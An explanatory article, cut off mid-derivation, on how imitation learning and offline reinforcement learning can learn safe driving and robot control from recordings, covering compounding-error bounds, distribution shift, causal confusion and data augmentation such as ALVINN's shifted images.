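# Learning safe behaviour from recorded data and demonstrations

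## What does it mean to learn safe behaviour without making real mistakes?

Learning from recorded behaviour is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of what people or other programs did, instead of from its own attempts. It includes imitation learning, in which the program copies a demonstrator, and offline reinforcement learning, in which it uses a fixed log of past decisions to find a better way of acting. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, adjusts and acts again, often millions of times. This suits games, but Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that elsewhere it can be expensive or, in driving and healthcare, dangerous. Where one bad attempt can injure somebody, the program has to learn most of the skill before it acts, and how much it can learn about acting safely from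 records is an open question.

### A car that learns to keep its lane

The company comma.ai has built software that learns lane-keeping from recordings of human drivers. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used up to 400,000 one-minute segments of driving, and the resulting software steered customers' cars.

The car's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, including its position in the lane, its heading and speed, the bend of the road and the other traffic. Cameras capture only part of the state. An *action* is what the car does at a given moment, which for Goff and colleagues is a desired turning curvature and a desired acceleration. The *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may involve chance, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A *trajectory* is one recorded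 run of states and actions from start to end, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, T. Goff and colleagues thinned their recordings to five frames a second, so one minute of driving gives T = 300. The human driver is the *demonstrator*.

To compare policies, a designer attaches a number to each step. A *reward* is a number to make large and a *cost* is a number to keep small. Suppose the cost c(s, a) is 1 for every step the car spends outside its lane and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy is then

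J(π) = E[ c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ],

where E averages over everything that chance decides: where the run starts, gusts of wind, other drivers, the policy's own random choices. If J(π) = 3, the car spends on average 3 of its 300 steps outside the lane. Many texts, that of Levine and colleagues among them, use the same letter for expected total reward, where higher is better. With costs, lower is better.

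That average depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy affects both what the car does in a given state and which states it reaches. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of the starting state, multiplied by the probability that the policy chooses each action and the probability that each action leads to the next state. A careful human driver rarely puts two wheels on the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of it. A slightly clumsier learner will end up there sooner or later, with little in its data about what to do next. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the trained agent meets is called *distribution shift*, and it can make small copying mistakes compound over a run.

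comma.ai's results show this effect. Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recordings with two others trained in simulators. On held-out recorded drives, the recordings-only policy predicted the human trajectory best, with an average error of 0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for the others. But when the policies had to steer in a test simulator, starting slightly out of position, it settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 scenarios, while the other two did so in all 24.

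### Why trial and error fails on the road

Trial and error can teach a real car to follow a lane. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, using a small electric car with no prior training. Their best version drove a 250-metre stretch without intervention after 11 training attempts, which took about fifteen minutes in all. The car could make mistakes because the road was private, an attempt ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, and a safety driver took over whenever the car strayed too far to recover and returned it to the middle of the lane.

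On a public road with no such driver, a system trained the same way would have to crash to learn. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a learner of this kind avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. In their experiments with the video game Pong, they declared one region of the screen catastrophic and heavily penalised the agent for entering it. The agent never quite stopped entering it, because it kept forgetting how bad the region was and had to enter it again to relearn.

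The "Heaven or Hell" problem, which frames *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), shows why no algorithm is enough by itself to make learning safe. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. Nothing the agent can observe distinguishes them. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, but avoiding both means giving up the chance of permanent high reward.

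Marcus Hutter worked through an earlier version of this problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In one of two possible worlds, choosing action 0 at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step, and choosing action 1 brings no reward at any step. In the other world, the actions are swapped. An agent that knows which world it is in collects m units of reward in m steps. An agent that doesn't know must still choose, and whichever action it picks, it would collect zero in one of the worlds. Choosing at random doesn't remove the risk. An agent that picks action 0 with probability p gets no reward with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, so in at least one of them its chance of getting no reward is at least a half. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent has no information about which world it is in when it chooses.

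Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that every state can eventually be reached from every other, a property called ergodicity, so any mistake can be put right. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption fails in many practical applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophic action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the assumption and study agents that explore enough to guarantee eventually optimal behaviour in any computable environment. Such an agent can never stop trying everything. They prove that, if the environment does not offer near-perfect reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer bring about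 its own destruction.

Hutter suggests a more lenient count, in which the wrong turn at the fork is a single error, because nobody deserves much blame for a choice made with too little information. By that count, an agent in hell may be behaving perfectly, since no other policy would do better from there. Plaut and colleagues reject this way of counting for high-stakes uses, because a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Hutter's rule seems fair for assigning blame, but Plaut and colleagues are right when the decision is whether to let a car onto the road, because what matters then is the damage.

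The puzzle is also more extreme than driving, where steering into a ditch looks different from steering along a lane to anyone who knows what a ditch is. But a learner has to get that knowledge from somewhere, and a guarantee of safety requires information from outside its own trials. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests agents on an old maze problem that includes such a source. Heaven and hell lie at the two ends of a fork and may swap places between runs, and a priest at the far end of the maze can tell the agent which is which. The best agent first walks away from its goal to consult the priest. Recordings of human drivers can provide this kind of outside information for a car, but only for situations those drivers met.

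### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a policy safe may mean that its expected cost is low, that it keeps some cost under a fixed limit, or that it avoids catastrophe. A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another, as three imaginary cars show. Each run lasts one minute, or 300 steps. The cost is 1 for every step outside the lane plus 0.2 for every step spent crawling or stationary. A separate limit allows an average of no more than one step outside the lane per run.

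The crawler stays in its lane and never goes faster than walking pace. The corner-cutter keeps up with the traffic but crosses the line for three steps in each run, always where the road is clear. The swerver drives perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000. In the other run, it leaves the road, hits a tree and stays there for the last 200 steps.

| Car | Expected steps outside lane | Expected slow steps | J(π) | Keeps the limit? | Chance of a crash per run |
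|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | 0 | 300 | 60 | Yes | 0 |
| Corner-cutter | 3 | 0 | 3 | No | 0 |
| Swerver | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | Yes | 1 in 1,000 |

The swerver has by far the lowest expected cost of the three and stays within the limit, but it hits a tree about once every seventeen hours of driving. The corner-cutter never crashes but exceeds the limit. The crawler has by far the highest expected cost, yet most passengers would rather be in it than in the swerver. Saunders and colleagues make the same distinction when they call slow driving tolerable in a learner but hitting pedestrians unacceptable from the start.

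An obvious fix is to increase the penalty for a crash. With a penalty of one million, the swerver's J rises to about 1,000 and the swerver drops to last place. This works on paper, but the designer has to choose the penalty, and the ranking then depends on how well they can estimate a very rare event. Some learning methods cannot use such a large penalty. One that Saunders and colleagues tried clips every reward to plus or minus 1, so no penalty could outweigh the points available.

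Under a safety limit, the agent seeks the most reward it can get among the policies that keep the limit, so a faster trip cannot make up for breaking it. Limits vary a good deal in what they apply to, and Wachi and colleagues compare seven common formulations. A designer may cap the expected total cost, as in the table, the total cost in every single run, or the cost at every step, with a threshold that may change along the way as a speed limit does.

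*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a wrecked vehicle or a serious medical error as well as larger disasters. It gives each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe, provided none has happened yet, and multiplies these probabilities to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. A car that gets through each step with probability 0.9999 has about a 97% chance of surviving a minute of 300 steps, but only about a one in six chance of surviving an hour of 18,000 steps.

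Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost is not the same as a limit on the probability of collision. A suitable cost can, however, make the first limit imply the second. The chance that a car ever enters an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of steps it spends in unsafe states, so capping that number at 0.001 also caps the chance at 0.001. But this cap is stricter than intended. Each of the swerver's crashes adds 200 unsafe steps, so the car could crash at most once in 200,000 runs under a limit meant to allow one crash in 1,000.

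### Four kinds of help

At a minimum, a learner has only demonstrations, which record states and the actions people took in them, without scores. In the fork example, the learner watches somebody walk to heaven and follows. This approach assumes that the demonstrator chose well, that the recording contains whatever the demonstrator was reacting to, and that the learner will meet similar states. Kendall and colleagues doubt the last assumption because nobody can collect expert examples of every scenario. Demonstrations also contain little information about the alternatives. A car can learn from good driving that people stay out of ditches and off the hard shoulder without learning which is worse.

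Logs with rewards or costs fill some of that gap. Because each step has a score, the learner can learn even from bad driving and may improve on whoever produced the log. Levine and colleagues allow that source, the *behaviour policy*, to be unknown. But the scores have to measure the right thing. Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward progress up to the first infraction, and noted that a car might then avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. The log must also cover the actions that a better policy would take. If every traveller in the log took the same path, the log contains no score for the other path. Similarly, logs from careful drivers contain few accidents.

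A third possibility is a simulator learned from logs, in which the agent can crash any number of times. This relies on the strong assumption that the simulator is right about actions that nobody took. Goff and colleagues built one simulator by redrawing recorded frames from a shifted viewpoint. It treats the scene as fixed, so a neighbouring driver does not react when the car swerves towards them. It is usable only within about four metres of the recorded path, and its visual flaws grow with distance from that path, which gives the policy an unintended clue to its own position. Their other simulator, a *world model* that generates video, only partly reproduced a commanded half-metre sideways drift. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that policies can learn to exploit a model's inaccuracies, choosing actions that look optimal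 in simulation but fail on the road.

Finally, a human may be on call to answer a question or take control. This comes closest to the priest in the maze, but the world must move slowly enough for a person to step in, and a safe action must still be available when they do. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the overseer and deliberately chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. A driver who has entered a bend much too fast may have no such correction left. Oversight also takes a lot of labour. A person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours of training, and the same scheme would have taken years of human time on other Atari games. If the human acts only on request, the agent must also recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues address this problem in their theorems about mentors.

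Real systems combine these kinds of help. The comma.ai driving policy learned from recorded driving, practised in a learned simulator (a world model), and was then used on the road with a human behind the wheel. Over about two months with 500 users, the version trained in the world model was engaged for 52% of the distance driven. Goff and colleagues chose that measure because drivers of such a system are expected to take over sometimes. It shows how much people used the system while supervising it, but not how often the policy would have crashed alone.

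## Why does a policy that copies its demonstrators accurately still go wrong when it acts?

comma.ai's recordings-only policy, which predicted human driving best but steered worst in simulation, learned by *behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. An engineer cuts the recorded runs into pairs, each made up of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it, and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. As Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write it in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, training looks for the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, which also trains programs to label photographs.

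One cause of failure is distribution shift, which most of the theory concerns. A policy's mistakes can lead it into situations that the demonstrations did not cover, whereas mislabelling one photograph does not change which photograph a classifier sees next. The other cause is that the policy may have learned to react to the wrong cues, which predict the demonstrator's actions well in the recorded data but no longer indicate the right action once the policy is in control.

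### How one slip can spoil the rest of a run

Let ε be the copying error: the average probability, over the states the demonstrator visits, that the policy picks a different action. Let π* be the demonstrator's policy, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper:

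J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The argument for the bound is easiest to follow when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. For example, the demonstrator and the policy might drive identical cars that start in the same place and meet the same gusts and traffic. The cars stay in the same state as long as both drivers choose the same actions.

Let e_t be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the state the demonstrator reaches at step t. The average of e₁, …, e_T is ε, so their sum is Tε. If the cars part for the first time at step t, they were together until then, so the policy was in a state that the demonstrator reaches. The probability of a first parting at step t is therefore at most e_t. Adding these up gives

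P(the cars have parted by step t) ≤ e₁ + … + e_t ≤ Tε.

Until the two cars diverge, they incur the same costs. After that, the policy incurs at worst a cost of 1 at a step where the demonstrator incurs 0. The expected extra cost at any one step is therefore at most Tε, and over T steps it is at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect.

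Suppose the policy slips with probability ε at each step, never recovers from its first slip, and pays 1 at that step and every later one. The chance that it has slipped by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summing this over the run gives the expected cost:

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε.

If the policy instead recovers immediately from every mistake, it makes an average of only Tε mistakes over T steps. The figures below are for ε = 0.001, which means the policy agrees with its demonstrator 99.9% of the time.

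| Steps in the run, T | Every slip repaired at once | First slip never repaired | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 41 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Making a run ten times as long multiplies the total cost by ten if the policy can recover from slips, and by about 75 if it can't. Without recovery, the cost in short runs is close to half the bound, because a slip happens on average halfway through the run and affects only the remaining steps. In long runs the cost grows more slowly than the bound, because the policy can't be off the road for longer than the whole run. At T = 1,000 the bound allows a cost of 1 at every step, which is already the maximum possible, so it tells us nothing new.

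Quadratic growth occurs in an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006 and Ross and colleagues cite, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. The previous item is always correct in training but is the program's own last output in use, so one error keeps the program wrong until another error cancels it. With ε = 0.001, the formula Ross and colleagues quote gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

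The gap between the middle columns of the table reflects how well a policy recovers after it drifts from the demonstrator's trajectories, which a score on held-out recordings does not measure. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the general point that a good fit to the demonstrator's data guarantees agreement with the demonstrator only near those trajectories. This limitation motivates methods such as DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels states that the learner reached.

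### Counting spoiled runs instead of spoiled steps

For over a decade, many researchers took the T² in the bound as evidence against behaviour cloning itself. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this reading is too pessimistic. They accept the inequality, but ask how small the copying error becomes as the demonstrator supplies more runs, and whether longer runs make copying harder.

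The method is behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, which is already standard in practice. At each step, the policy incurs a penalty of log(1/π(a|s)), where a is the action the demonstrator took in state s. The penalty is 0.01 if the policy gave that action a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the penalties over a run add up to the log loss of the entire sequence of actions. Minimising the total therefore means finding the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable.

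Suppose the demonstrator supplies n runs, the learner picks from a set Π of |Π| candidate policies, and total cost varies by at most R from one run to another. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the extra cost is at most 14% of R with 1,000 recorded runs and at most 1.4% with 10,000. The bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon T, but R and Π can both depend on it.

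R depends on how the designer scales the costs. If every step can cost up to 1, then R = T, and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the only cost is 1 for a failed run, then R = 1, and the extra cost does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues call their result "horizon-independent" in the sense that it does not depend on T when R is held fixed. In the same terms, the older analysis has R multiplied by T, which gives T² when every step can cost up to 1.

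The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, and that the set Π of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's policy exactly, a condition known as *realizability*. It also requires that log|Π| not grow with the horizon T, which generally means using one policy for all steps. If the learner fits a separate policy to each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic dependence on T returns.

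The proof replaces the per-step error with the probability that the policy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. In the two-car picture, the cars share every state until they first part, so the probability that they ever part is the same whichever driver chooses the route. A learner can therefore estimate it from the demonstrator's runs alone. The policy does worse than the demonstrator by at most R times this probability, and log-loss training reduces the probability at a rate of log|Π|/n, however long the runs are.

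This is consistent with T²ε if ε can change with the length of the run. In the table above, ε stayed at 0.001 as the runs got longer, so the share of runs containing a slip rose from about 10% at T = 100 to 63% at T = 1,000. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, a fixed number of recorded runs limits that share even as the runs get longer. If it is still about 10% at T = 1,000, then ε must be about 0.0001, and a policy that never recovers loses about 48 steps on average instead of 368. That is ten times the loss at T = 100, for a run ten times as long. The per-step error can shrink because a longer recording contains more steps by the same policy, which gives more chances to detect a candidate that differs from the demonstrator.

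Counting mismatches achieves the same rate as log loss if every candidate policy is deterministic and training ends with no mismatches. But real training nearly always leaves some error. The remaining share of mismatched steps can be multiplied by RT, whereas the remaining log loss of whole runs is multiplied only by R.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. In both, they used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrator and forced it to act deterministically. The copier had the same architecture but started from random weights. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, rescaling the rewards to keep the demonstrator's average score fixed. For a given number of recorded runs, the gap between copier and demonstrator hardly changed as the horizon grew, and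 in BeamRider it narrowed slightly. In a third task, completing strings of nested brackets, the gap grew with length. Longer strings need a more complicated demonstrator, which is harder to copy.

These are fair tests of the theorem, but they satisfy its assumptions by design, because a network can represent another network of the same shape. Nobody has shown that a network can exactly represent a human driver, and humans also vary. For demonstrators who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed can grow with T² in the worst case, and that interactive correction does not avoid this without further assumptions.

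A drawer-opening task shows how realizability can fail. Lazzati and colleagues studied human demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In this task, the person guides the gripper to a drawer handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The scene doesn't change during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long it has been waiting. It therefore predicts "wait" with some probability and "move" with the rest, which makes it depart from the demonstrator and end up in unfamiliar states. More data cannot fix this, because no policy without memory can do what the person did.

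*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports evidence that this kind of mismatch matters more than a shortage of data. Its learners copied experts that had information the learners lacked. Behaviour cloning was competitive on easier simulated bodies, such as a walker, but fell behind on a humanoid and a dog. The error of behaviour cloning depended strongly on the horizon, whereas Foster and colleagues found flat curves for learners that could represent their demonstrators. On this evidence, the theorem holds in the case it covers, but many practical systems fall outside that case.

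### When no action can be copied exactly

The arguments so far count disagreements, which works for discrete actions such as chess moves or words, but a steering angle is a real number. If the human turned the wheel 2.13 degrees and the policy turns it 2.14, that counts as a disagreement, and the policy will disagree in this way at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a reasonably smooth function from n exact samples to within an error of about 1/n and still have an expected rate of exact mismatches of 1. With ε = 1, the bound T²ε still holds but is useless, and the chance that the two cars ever part is also 1.

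The outcome then depends on the size of each deviation and how the physical system responds to it. Simchowitz and colleagues begin with systems in which small errors should do little lasting harm. They call a system *exponentially stable* if the effect of any small push shrinks by a constant factor at each step, as a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom. They require this both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. They also require the demonstrator to be deterministic and to respond smoothly to changes in the state.

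Even so, small copying errors grow exponentially in some specially constructed tasks. With enough data, a learner can make its average error on the demonstrator's states arbitrarily small. But for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, at least one of these tasks makes the policy's error when it acts at least a constant times 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for T = 100 and over two million for T = 300. A policy is simple if its average action varies smoothly with the state and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. An ordinary smooth neural network with fixed noise on its output is simple in this sense.

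The proof rests on two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates, x and y, and two controls, u and v. With one convenient choice of constants, the next values x′ and y′ are

System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v

System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, y′ = 0.2y + v.

With u = v = 0, both systems settle at zero. In System 1, x would grow if y did not counteract it. Each system's demonstrator also keeps it stable. The demonstrator sets u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x in System 1, and u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0 in System 2.

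Every recording in this region starts with x = 0. When x = 0, both demonstrators use u = −0.6y and v = 0, which keeps x at exactly zero while y shrinks. The two sets of recordings are identical, and neither shows how to react when x is not zero.

A learner that matches the recordings will choose u = ax − 0.6y, where a is its guess about the missing reaction. The term −0.6y cancels the influence of y on the error x, so each step simply multiplies x by 1.4 + a in System 1 and by −0.9 + a in System 2. The error shrinks in System 1 only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in System 2 only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no single value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the error grow by 15% per step in either system, which is more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

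The remaining step is to move x slightly off zero. Simchowitz and colleagues do this by starting half the runs in another region, where the demonstrator computes a complicated function of the state to land exactly at x = 0. The learner only approximates that function, so it lands slightly to one side. The rest of their proof extends this argument from straight-line rules to smooth ones, which are approximately straight near zero.

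The learner could avoid the explosion by doing nothing, since both systems are stable when left alone, but then it would not be copying the demonstrator. In simulations of their construction, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the policy's error when acting rose during training, while its error on held-out recordings fell. More elaborate policies, including ones that commit to several actions at a time, did better than plain cloning, but feeding the system random noise did better than every learned policy.

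The lower bound applies to the trained policy, regardless of the training method. It therefore also applies to offline reinforcement learning that returns a simple policy, even when the learner is given the costs. Knowing how the system responds to its controls would help, because the learner could then discard any policy that makes the system unstable.

The second negative result is for systems that only the demonstrator keeps stable, as a rider keeps a bicycle upright. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can grow like 2^T, again up to a cap, for every method that learns from recordings alone, even if its policy has memory, switches suddenly or is random. The result requires the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of T. In one dimension, they describe policies that avoid the problem.

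Plain behaviour cloning provably avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator stabilises the system and the demonstrator's states are spread out enough around the usual path. This is one reason to add noise while people demonstrate.

### Which growth rate applies?

The results sound contradictory because each measures copying error differently.

| Result | What counts as a copying error | Conditions | Extra cost in the worst case |
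|---|---|---|---|
| The T²ε bound | Share of steps with a different action | Cost per step between 0 and 1 | T² times the error |
| Foster and colleagues | Chance of any different action in a run | Deterministic demonstrator among the candidates; one shared policy | T times the error if each step can cost 1 |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | Distance between actions | Continuous actions; unknown system; simple policy | Exponential in T, up to a cap |
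| Simchowitz and colleagues, possibly unstable system | Distance between actions | Continuous actions; unknown system; any policy | Exponential in T, up to a cap |

A program choosing among a few dozen buttons can agree exactly with its demonstrator, so the result of Foster and colleagues may apply. For a car or a robot arm, a designer has to ask how a small error affects what the machine does next. The exponential results show only that small errors grow this quickly in some systems. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues found no growth with the horizon there.

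How fast a policy's error grows can depend on how the robot takes its commands. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the error of a policy without memory can grow like 2^T, even when the system itself never magnifies a difference in state or action. But many robot arms take a target position as their action and move more or less straight to it, so the next state depends almost entirely on the latest command. For such arms, Lazzati and colleagues find worst-case growth closer to T².

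*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) suggests that compounding error causes only part of the trouble in robotics. On several LIBERO tasks, a policy without memory predicted held-out human actions about as well as a policy that acted on slightly older images, yet completed the task noticeably less often. Compounding error played a large part only with 100 demonstrations, the smallest dataset tried. With more data, it mattered less than whether the demonstrator's behaviour depended on memory.

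### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also fail because it has learned to predict the demonstrator's action from something that did not cause it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem *causal confusion* in 2019. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, a cloned policy may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions almost perfectly. But when the policy drives, the light never comes on because nobody has braked, so the policy never brakes.

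De Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input in simple control tasks and video games. The learner with this extra information did worse when it acted. This is surprising because in ordinary supervised learning, an extra input that improves prediction normally helps. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to guide training, traces the problem to the training objective. Behaviour cloning rewards accurate prediction, whether the learner relies on a cause or on something that merely accompanies it.

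The previous action is the cue of this kind that a policy is most likely to rely on, since people mostly keep doing what they were just doing. Researchers call a policy that relies on it a *copycat*. Imagine a one-minute recording in which a car waits at a red light for 150 steps, then drives for 150. A policy that always repeats its last action disagrees with the driver at only one step in 300, so its accuracy is 99.7%. When it controls the car, it never leaves the light. The average accuracy is misleading because it counts every step equally, and the policy is wrong at the only step where the driver made a decision.

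Unlike a slip on an unfamiliar stretch of road, this failure can happen in familiar scenes, such as at a green light, even though the policy was trained on thousands of them. More recordings of the same sort would do little to help, because repeating the last action would also predict the actions in those recordings well.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, note that an earlier paper rejected the causal explanation and attributed the failure to a shift in the data caused by feedback. Both explanations fit the traffic light example. In the recordings, the previous action comes from a driver who responds to the light, but in use it comes from the policy itself, so its relation to the right action changes. The causal explanation is still useful because it identifies which input to test.

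#### Driving tests

Driving planners often receive the car's own speed and recent movement as inputs. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a planner can score surprisingly well on recorded drives using these inputs alone. Some planners barely changed their plans when researchers severely corrupted the camera images, but reacted strongly when researchers altered the speed reading. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) calls this driving "by inertia" and, to address it, separates the part of the network that processes the scene from the part that processes the car's motion.

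Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested this in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They trained a leading motion-prediction network on about 487,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic to predict the next eight seconds from one second of history. They then let it drive in a simulator where other cars reacted. On 3,888 test scenes with the original destinations, it got within two metres of the goal 51% of the time. Replaying the recorded human path succeeded in 82% of scenes, falling short of 100% because other cars no longer behaved as they had in the recording.

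Zhou and colleagues then kept the same first second of history but changed the destination, so that a car that had gone straight might now have to turn left. This produced 9,096 scenes. The network's success rate fell to 21% when it followed its most probable path, but they note that this comparison is unfair because that path is chosen without regard to the new goal. When they chose whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the goal, the success rate was 31%. Some of the remaining drop may come from manoeuvres that are harder or rarer, so the test does not isolate the copycat effect. It does show that performance on recorded destinations overstates how well the planner can drive to others.

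Zhou and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in the simulator, which raised success on the changed destinations from 31% to 50%. Their figures also show collisions rising from 16% of scenes to 22%, and departures from the road from 9% to 27%, although they describe the result as safer. The car had mostly stopped getting stuck, but some runs that used to end with it stationary now ended in a crash.

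A sharper test changes a cause and an irrelevant detail separately. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tests released driving policies this way. It adds a pedestrian to real camera frames or alters the lighting, then records whether the plan becomes more or less cautious. A planner that reacts to causes should slow for the pedestrian but keep the same plan when only the lighting changes.

#### Robot tests

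Robot designers have often kept policies from copying past actions by withholding earlier observations. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies see only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often makes them worse. But a robot without memory cannot reliably do a job with several similar stages, because it cannot recall, for example, whether it has already put the part in the box. *BPP* also notes that copying past actions is only one risk, since a long sequence of images contains many other accidental patterns.

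Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether current robot policies still behave like copycats. They recorded policies performing three simulated tasks and trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one, then did the same for the human demonstrations. If the policy's actions are easier to predict this way than the human's, the policy relies too heavily on its own past actions.

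Older policies that output a single best-guess action repeated their own past actions. *Diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action, had the opposite problem. Their successive actions were much less connected than the demonstrators', and giving them a longer history lowered their success rate. Torne and colleagues improved them by also training them to reconstruct their own past actions, which would make little sense for a policy that already repeated them. A designer therefore cannot assume that a robot policy with a long memory will repeat itself, since it may instead fail to use what it has seen.

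Other false cues come from the surroundings. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained a two-armed robot to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The robot's performance dropped sharply after a mild change to the surroundings, because the policy had learned to act partly on the background.

Guo and colleagues found a case in which the false cue is part of the answer the network has to learn. They leave a large robot model unchanged and have a person take over when it errs. A small network then learns a correction to add to the model's action, equal to the person's action minus the model's. If the small network receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and has to learn the person's whole action from the camera images. Guo and colleagues prove that this training problem is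 equivalent to cloning the person from scratch, so more data cannot remove the flaw.

They fix this by hiding the model's action from the correcting network. With two hours of human data, success on a real task, inserting a plug into a socket, rose from 10% to 53%. The 10% is for the uncorrected model, so the gain reflects the whole method, not just the effect of hiding the action.

Guo and colleagues describe causal confusion as a persistent risk in imitation learning, because each known case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The general remedy they acknowledge is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches, as DAgger does, but they call this expensive. In the traffic light example, this would mean letting the policy sit through the green light and having a person label each of those steps "go".

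## How can a learner practise recovering from mistakes that nobody may make?

A person can label a policy's mistakes only after it makes them, which on a public road may be too late to prevent an accident. Recordings of people recovering from mistakes would help, but competent people seldom need to recover. For over thirty years, engineers have produced examples of recovery without accidents by altering the recordings or disturbing the people making them. More recently, they have built simulators from logs and let policies make mistakes in them.

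### Shifted images and invented swerves

Around 1990, a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University by watching a person drive for about five minutes. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the network never saw how to return to it. Its designer, Dean Pomerleau, considered having the driver swerve on purpose. But he explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that the network would have copied the swerve off the road as well as the return, unless somebody switched learning off and on each time. Swerving in traffic would also have been dangerous.

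Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, altered the images instead. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. Each new image needed its own steering direction. Pomerleau chose the arc that would take the van to the point the person had been steering towards, two or three seconds ahead. If that point is l metres ahead and d metres to the side, the radius r of the arc satisfies (r − d)² + l² = r², so

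r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

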